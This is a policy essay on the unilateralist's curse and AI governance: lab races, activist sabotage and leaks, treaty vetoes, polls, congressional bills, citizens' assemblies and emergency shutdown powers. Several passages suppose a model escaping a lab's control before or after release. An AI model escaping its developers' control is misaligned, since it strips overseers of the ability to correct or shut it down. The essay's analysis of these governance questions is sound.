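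Joseph Rotblat's career shows how fear of a rival can overcome restraint. In 1939 Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised that splitting uranium could set off an enormous explosion, and he vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which by Bostrom et al.'s account triggered Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

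The law might also make it hard for the labs to decide as a group. Anthropic has raised the possibility of a coordinated pause, but Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might prevent one. In an earlier version of the curse paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) worried that their principle could help groups that were already powerful, such as mafia bosses whose cartel would fall apart if each followed his own judgment. Labs that learned to decide together when to stop could also decide together what to charge, which antitrust law has good reason to prevent. Leaving the decision to each country's law would avoid that problem but recreate the curse among countries, because the most optimistic government would be the most likely to let its labs continue.

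### Campaigners, saboteurs and governments

Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that lab employees asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. Campaigners like these may be wrong about AI risk, but their petitions bind no one, so the curse gives no reason to keep unusually worried people from speaking. The paper on the curse recommends collective deliberation, which would go worse without them.

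For activists, the curse applies to direct action. The forum post *Why aren't we engaging in direct action* suggested sabotaging AI computing infrastructure, on the model of environmental sabotage. Even if almost everyone in the movement expected this to backfire, a few people who disagreed could do it anyway and damage the whole movement's reputation. Some people in the movement have made the same argument against blockading OpenAI's offices. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat purportedly made by a senior member of the group Stop AI. Stop AI and another group, PauseAI, both condemned violence, but condemnation cannot physically prevent someone from acting.

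Leaks also fit the model of the unilateralist's curse. An employee who publishes a powerful AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, takes an irreversible step that many colleagues could also have taken. The case is less clear if she leaks evidence that her lab has hidden a danger. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who gave the press the Pentagon Papers, secret documents showing how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought he shouldn't leak them, so a vote among those people would have kept them secret. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the imagined vote could include outsiders, many of whom would have approved. Outsiders cannot judge a secret they have not heard, but the 2013 version of the paper suggests asking how they would vote if they knew it. An employee at an AI lab could ask herself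 the same question before leaking.

A single government could also impose its judgment on the world. It might attack data centres abroad, or cut off a component that every lab needs and only its own firms make. The government most frightened of AI would then decide for everyone, just as the most optimistic lab does by building. A government that halts only its own labs has less power over other countries because foreign labs can continue, though it may change which of them leads.

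A treaty has the opposite weakness. The 2016 paper counts treaties that every signatory must ratify among the cases where one party can spoil an initiative. If a halt would do good, with a value of +1, and five powers must all agree to it, then on the model's assumptions at least one of them wrongly refuses 58% of the time. At present any leading lab can build and any major power can block a treaty, so mistakes at both levels favour continued building. The paper acknowledges, however, that some vetoes in the UN Security Council reflect national interests rather than honest disagreement about the common good. If a power refuses a halt because it expects to win the race, its refusal is not a mistake that better deliberation could correct.

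### If several bodies can refuse

If a lab needs permission from several bodies, such as a national regulator, independent evaluators and foreign governments, and each can refuse, the most pessimistic one decides. This is a risk of requiring multiple approvals, which is a natural response to the unilateralist's curse. The philosopher William MacAskill calls it the "bureaucrat's curse" in *EA and the current funding situation* (2022). He was writing about charitable projects, where he had seen people hesitate over good plans because one person objected strongly. Davis (2020) makes the same point about censorship in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*. If any member of a review board can suppress an article, a member who does so acts as unilaterally as an author who publishes against everyone's advice.

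The number of refusals needed to block a system should depend on how much worse a wrong approval is than a wrong refusal. With the error rates in the table, and with harmful and beneficial systems equally common, requiring all five approvals instead of four makes sense only if a wrong approval is about 150 times as bad as a wrong refusal. Few ordinary products could meet that condition, but a system that might kill everyone could, though the deaths of patients waiting for its benefits would also make a wrong refusal worse. Unlike the 2016 model, this calculation does not assume that a much larger harm is much easier to notice. Panel members could also apply the principle of conformity to their own decisions. Armstrong advises people who can block a project alone to raise their estimate of its benefits.

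### Mavericks and shared mistakes

Armstrong agrees that the paper's argument is true, but he doubts that it matters in much of ordinary life, because institutions already catch many of the errors. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, since later trials are designed to detect them. Markets benefit when entrepreneurs pursue ideas that most people think worthless. Both examples depend on someone being able to stop a bad project later. Armstrong contrasts them with leaded petrol, which companies introduced in the 1920s, when governments were not equipped to regulate pollution. If a lab built an uncontrollable AI system, nobody could correct the mistake.

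History is a more awkward problem for the principle of conformity, as Bostrom and colleagues admit. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed, so it is "not at all clear" that conformity would have made the past better. The 2013 version of the paper concedes that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures. They add that earlier societies may have demanded so much conformity that the curse did some good by pushing the other way, or that humanity may have been lucky, in effect placing one large bet on science and winning it.

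If the good results of past unilateral action were luck, people should adopt the principle of conformity now. If strong pressure to conform still exists, discouraging people further from acting alone could make matters worse. Labs seem to face less of this pressure than whistleblowers do. People who build powerful AI gain investment and prestige, so little holds back an over-optimistic lab. An employee who wants to expose a danger has to overcome loyalty to colleagues and fear for her career. The principle therefore applies more strongly to the lab than to the employee.

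*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further and calls the principle another obstacle to progress. It cites Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis. Neither case fits the model, which assumes that everyone involved means well and that they disagree only about what serves the common good. Slaveholders and Nazis did not mean well. The essay also claims that where caution is warranted, as with weapons technology, people already understand the dangers and altruists acting alone are a minor factor. Readers replied that some new technologies could do irreversible harm on a global scale, and one reader answered that people in every age could say the same. That is true, but if an earlier act had killed everyone, no one would be left to record it.

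The model's weakest point when applied to AI may be its assumption that agents' errors are independent. If all five agents made the same error, they would take the harmful act 16% of the time instead of 58%, so the curse would disappear, but a majority vote would also fail 16% of the time instead of 3%. A shared bias is worse. If everyone overrates the act by 1, each agent has an even chance of favouring it, so at least one of the five goes ahead 97% of the time and a majority vote approves the act half the time. Davis calls bias across a whole community "a different, and harder, problem".

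AI labs hire from the same small field, read the same research and profit from the same conclusion, so they probably share some of their mistakes. Campaigners may also share mistakes. One reader of the LessWrong essay argued that when most people take their opinion from a single guru, their agreement adds little to what the guru already thought. A thousand signatures on a letter are weak evidence about AI risk if the signatories all learned about it from the same few writers. A consensus among five labs is also weak evidence if their researchers trained together.

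## Does building AI, or halting it, need a democratic mandate?

The public may have to decide whether to build more powerful AI if neither agreement among the labs nor a long list of signatures can settle the question. A decision has a democratic mandate when the people it binds or affects have authorised it through a procedure that treats them as equals. Neither the labs building AI nor the campaigners calling for a halt have such a mandate, and they disagree about which of them needs one.

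### Who has to ask first

Torres (2026) complains in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* that AI companies talk about respecting democracy while deploying extremely dangerous technologies "without the consent of the people". The companies could reply that the people haven't consented to a halt either. Critics would then need to explain why building AI requires permission but refraining from building it doesn't.

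The usual reason for requiring a mandate to build AI but not to halt it is that training a dangerous system exposes everyone to it, and declining to train one exposes nobody. A society that waits can also build later, but it cannot go back if it builds and loses control.

In early 2024, Lazar and Pascal asked in *AGI and Democracy* whether democracies should allow companies to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) at all. They defined AGI as a system that matches or beats the median human at any cognitive task. Their first answer was no, because a few people at a few companies were making a choice that would transform everyone's life. They wanted the public to give a "greenlight" before anyone argued about guardrails, and they cited human cloning as a technology societies had chosen to hold back.

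Lazar and Pascal's argument applies even if AGI kills no one and does what people tell it. Such an AGI would probably govern better than officials do, so people would give it more and more of the work and eventually let it set their priorities. People could still formally overrule it, but Lazar and Pascal cite decades of research on automation in which human supervisors failed at critical moments. A public that authorised AGI might therefore be unable to reverse its decision. This forecast about human laziness could be wrong, but it gives a reason to ask the public for permission even if the technical safety problems are solved.

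These arguments show that a lab needs nobody's permission to stop, but not that a government can force it to stop without permission. To enforce a halt, a state would have to inspect data centres and punish people who carried on, and the all-subjected principle gives those people a say.

A halt also permanently removes some choices. Suppose that AI would have produced a cure for a disease that kills 100,000 people a year, and a halt delays the cure by three years. The 300,000 people who die in the meantime can't benefit when work resumes. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, the halt would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 1 in 27,000. If AI would instead have prevented half of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, the halt would have to cut the risk by about one percentage point. Whether waiting is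 the cautious choice therefore depends on how much good AI would do and on whether researchers would use the delay to make it safer.

Halts can be hard to lift, too. The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA ended within a year, but the scientists had imposed it on themselves. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, warn that temporary emergency measures often become permanent. They also explain that Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes a permanent failure to reach technological maturity. They doubt that many people share this view, but someone who does will not consider a long halt the safe option.

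Defenders of the labs can add that nobody voted on electricity or the internet. Requiring a vote on every invention would have been a bad rule. But governments could regulate those technologies after seeing what went wrong, and they might not get that chance with AI.

Courts face a similar problem when they don't yet know who is right. A judge may temporarily forbid an owner to demolish a disputed building, because demolition would make the trial pointless, but the judge also considers how the delay will harm the owner. By the same reasoning, a short halt with an expiry date needs less authority than a permanent ban, and much less than building a system that might be impossible to switch off. Ordinary legislation seems enough for the short halt, though each renewal would make it more like a permanent ban.

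### Campaigning and imposing

Asking for a halt requires no mandate. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies, asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards set by government rather than by the companies. They asked for regulation, but a petition for a halt would be equally legitimate, because senators could ignore it, opponents could send their own, and voters could remove senators who chose badly.

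Campaigners would have more to justify if, as Cremer and Kemp argue, a small group has already defined what counts as existential risk for everyone else. They say the field grew out of a "techno-utopian approach" that combines transhumanism, the hope that people will become something more than human, with the moral views that more happy lives are always better and that the distant future matters most. The field's best-known definitions therefore cover the loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. Under Bostrom's definition, a billion years of sustainable and equal life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, and so would extinction in a nuclear war.

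Cremer and Kemp think few people would agree. They cite a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association in which 90% of the 760 respondents were men and the median age was in the early thirties. Wealthy donors pay for much of the research, and its ideas have reached a UN Secretary-General's report and a British prime minister. Cremer and Kemp consider it undemocratic to let such a group define the danger for all of humanity.

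Cremer and Kemp anticipate the reply that the scholars they criticize don't make decisions. They answer that these scholars are deliberately gaining influence over those who do. That is true, but doctors who campaigned against smoking also sought influence, and few people would say they needed a mandate. Cremer and Kemp also accept that most people would presumably want to avoid extinction. Someone can support a halt because she doesn't want to die, without having any view about posthumans or the distant future.

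Their criticism applies at least as well to the people building AI. They fault the field for assuming that nobody can stop technological progress, and for recommending research on safe AGI instead of considering moratoria or surveying citizens. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* makes a related complaint, tracing talk of superintelligence to "particular corridors of power" and to people who build the systems they warn about.

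Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to examine proposals for reducing risk, and a wider public to approve them. It makes more sense to require this for laws than for speech, since people need to hear warnings before they can judge them. Showing that AI might kill people doesn't entitle campaigners to decide how much risk is too much, or how many years of medical progress to give up to reduce it.

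### Polls and public buy-in

Polls are the quickest way to find out what the public wants. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, describes an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 American adults from late September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Majorities in both parties said it was too fast (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans).

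Other polls found similar results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% held that view in February, while 19% were satisfied with the pace, 2% wanted it faster and 16% were unsure. YouGov (2026) put the share who thought AI was moving too fast at 71% in early May. On a similar question three weeks later, the share was that high only among Democrats; it was 66% among Republicans and 59% among independents. The labs can hardly claim public support for their current speed. But Lovely's forecast that nobody would vote to build this technology looks too strong, since about a third of the AP-NORC sample thought the pace was right or too slow.

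A person who answers "too fast" might want a ban, but might instead want only a safety test or fewer data centres nearby. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, but this doesn't show that they wanted development to stop.

Wording matters even more when pollsters ask who should be in charge. When Fox offered voters several choices, 28% picked the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 52% chose the federal government. Either poll could support a headline about whom Americans trust with AI. Respondents don't choose the question and rarely hear opposing arguments before answering, so a poll is better evidence of what people feel than of what they have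 authorised.

In October 2025 a statement by campaigners called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was both broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". This would make waiting the default, because the statement requires public support for lifting the prohibition but not for starting it. If a legislature enacted the ban, that could give it a democratic mandate.

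The statement's signatories didn't say how strong the support must be, or whose support counts. If "strong" means two-thirds, slightly more than a third of the public could keep the ban in place. Many countries give minorities a similar veto over constitutional amendments, and superintelligence would be a bigger change than most amendments. But if the ban itself passed by a bare majority, its opponents could fairly object that ending it takes many more votes than passing it did.

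### Elections and laws

Elections give winners authority, but the results rarely show what voters want on a single issue. A vote cast for a candidate because of rents or abortion doesn't show what the voter thinks about superintelligence. Data centres figured prominently in major races before the November 2026 midterms, according to Ortutay and Sanders, but 39% of the adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to handle AI well.

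A statute is more specific, and a later legislature can repeal it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford say would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both bills rely on independent organisations to check the models.

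The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft and the only one of the three with support from both parties. It would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use. Early testing matters because a system could escape control before its release. The draft would also let regulators limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities.

None of these proposals includes asking the public whether to build superintelligence. In Lazar and Pascal's terms, they are guardrails, although a power to limit the growth of capabilities is close to a power to withhold the green light. Congress would delegate that power to officials, as it does with medicines, so the mandate would be indirect.

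A democratic mandate might also come late. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. If a legislature moves more slowly than the technology, the labs decide by default, whatever legislators intend.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lot to represent a population. They hear evidence, deliberate, and then make a recommendation or decision. They can study a question in a way that poll respondents can't, and they don't have to seek re-election. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), the Yale political theorist Landemore proposed using such assemblies as part of a worldwide process.

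Her plan has three tiers, which run at different speeds. AI chatbots would first ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do and never do, and AI models would turn the answers into a draft global constitution within months. People would then debate the draft online, helped by AI facilitators. Finally, countries would hold local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly would ratify, amend or replace the text. If time ran out, the world would at least have the early draft.

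Landemore says earlier trials show that this can work. Anthropic trained a model on the principles from the exercise with about 1,000 Americans and found it less biased in some areas than the standard one. In 2022 Meta gathered nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries for online discussions about harassment in virtual reality. These trials are good evidence that ordinary people can deliberate about technology at scale, but weaker evidence that a company would obey them, because neither put the company's main business to a vote. Lazar and Pascal distinguish democratic inputs from democratic control, since whoever invites the input also decides which questions are open.

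Landemore acknowledges other weaknesses. Chatbot users are not a representative sample of humanity, and she cites an *Economist* investigation that found AI models often express more extreme values than the average person in 88 comparison countries. The labs would also still control the models that summarised everyone's views. She replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected them. That is a reasonable defence of an imperfect draft, but it works only if there is time for corrections. Her constitution would also not be legally binding. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments violate daily, though doing so still does some damage to their reputations.

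A month later, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, proposed in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that a global assembly independent of labs and governments could slow the race. They compare the race to a stag hunt, in which hunters who cooperate catch a stag but any of them can leave to catch a hare. Everyone prefers the stag, and a hunter leaves only if he expects the others to. Landemore and Tang deny that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

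Suppose that a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each of two countries, racing is worth 3 whatever the rival does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. Each country should slow down only if it thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to do the same. Landemore and Tang would raise that confidence through verification and a witness whom all sides find credible. Evaluators engaged by the labs, using the labs' own risk thresholds, can't reassure a rival government. An assembly might be more credible, but its members couldn't inspect a secret data centre, so most of the reassurance would have to come from verification. If either government values winning above a shared slowdown, these payoffs no longer apply and reassurance won't help.

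Members of an assembly can decide how much risk their society should accept and for what benefits, and later review whether officials respected those limits. But they are poorly placed to work out why a model has misbehaved, because that takes technical skill, speed and sometimes information too dangerous to share widely. France's Citizens' Convention on Climate had a suitable task, which was to turn an emissions target into policies while considering who should bear the burden.

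If an assembly accepts a one-in-a-million risk and leaves the measurement to experts, the experts' estimate may decide the outcome. Cremer and Kemp argue that such estimates already contain value judgments, which is a reason to let assembly members question rival experts. They also note a common complaint that citizens are far too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified organisms. A lab might expect an assembly to rule against it and dismiss the procedure as biased, but the public's greater caution could also be a fair judgment about risks the public would bear.

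### One country's majority

Suppose that after a long and honest debate, 60% of American voters choose to let the labs build superintelligence despite a real risk of extinction. The labs would have a better mandate than they have ever had, but about 96% of the people at risk are not American and would have had no vote.

*The perpetual technological cage* objects that all humanity would share the risks while the benefits went mainly to the United States, China or both. It also predicts that the first countries to build superintelligence would prevent others from following, much as the first nuclear powers used non-proliferation treaties. If so, even the all-subjected principle would give foreigners a say, because the winner could command them.

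A national vote to halt AI development is easier to defend than forcing other countries to stop, because it would leave foreign labs free to continue. Stopping those labs too would need much wider authority.

Requiring the whole world's agreement before anyone builds AI amounts to a ban for now, because no institution can give that agreement. It could also give authoritarian governments a veto on behalf of citizens they have never consulted. A global assembly chosen by lot would avoid giving governments that veto, but about one in six of its members would be Chinese, and Beijing would have to let them speak freely.

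### When there is no time to ask

A referendum would take too long if a model were escaping from a lab's control, but a legislature can authorize officials in advance to act. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as it passed. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a July bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies.

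Cremer and Kemp give reasons to keep such powers narrow. They describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments respond to danger by seizing power and avoiding scrutiny. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it became a foundation of America's surveillance network. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters in which governments that used more emergency provisions had more deaths, even after accounting for the severity of the disaster. This may be because badly run governments use more emergency powers, so the study doesn't prove that the powers caused the deaths, but it gives little support to the idea that they save lives.

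An order to shut down one model is among the safer emergency powers, because the company can keep a copy and restart it if the alarm was false. A legislature could make the order expire within weeks unless a court or Congress renewed it, and a citizens' assembly could set the limits beforehand and later judge how officials used the power. Builders can also claim an emergency. A government might say it must finish a dangerous system before a rival does and has no time to consult anyone. If that government were wrong, there might be no court or assembly left to review its decision.
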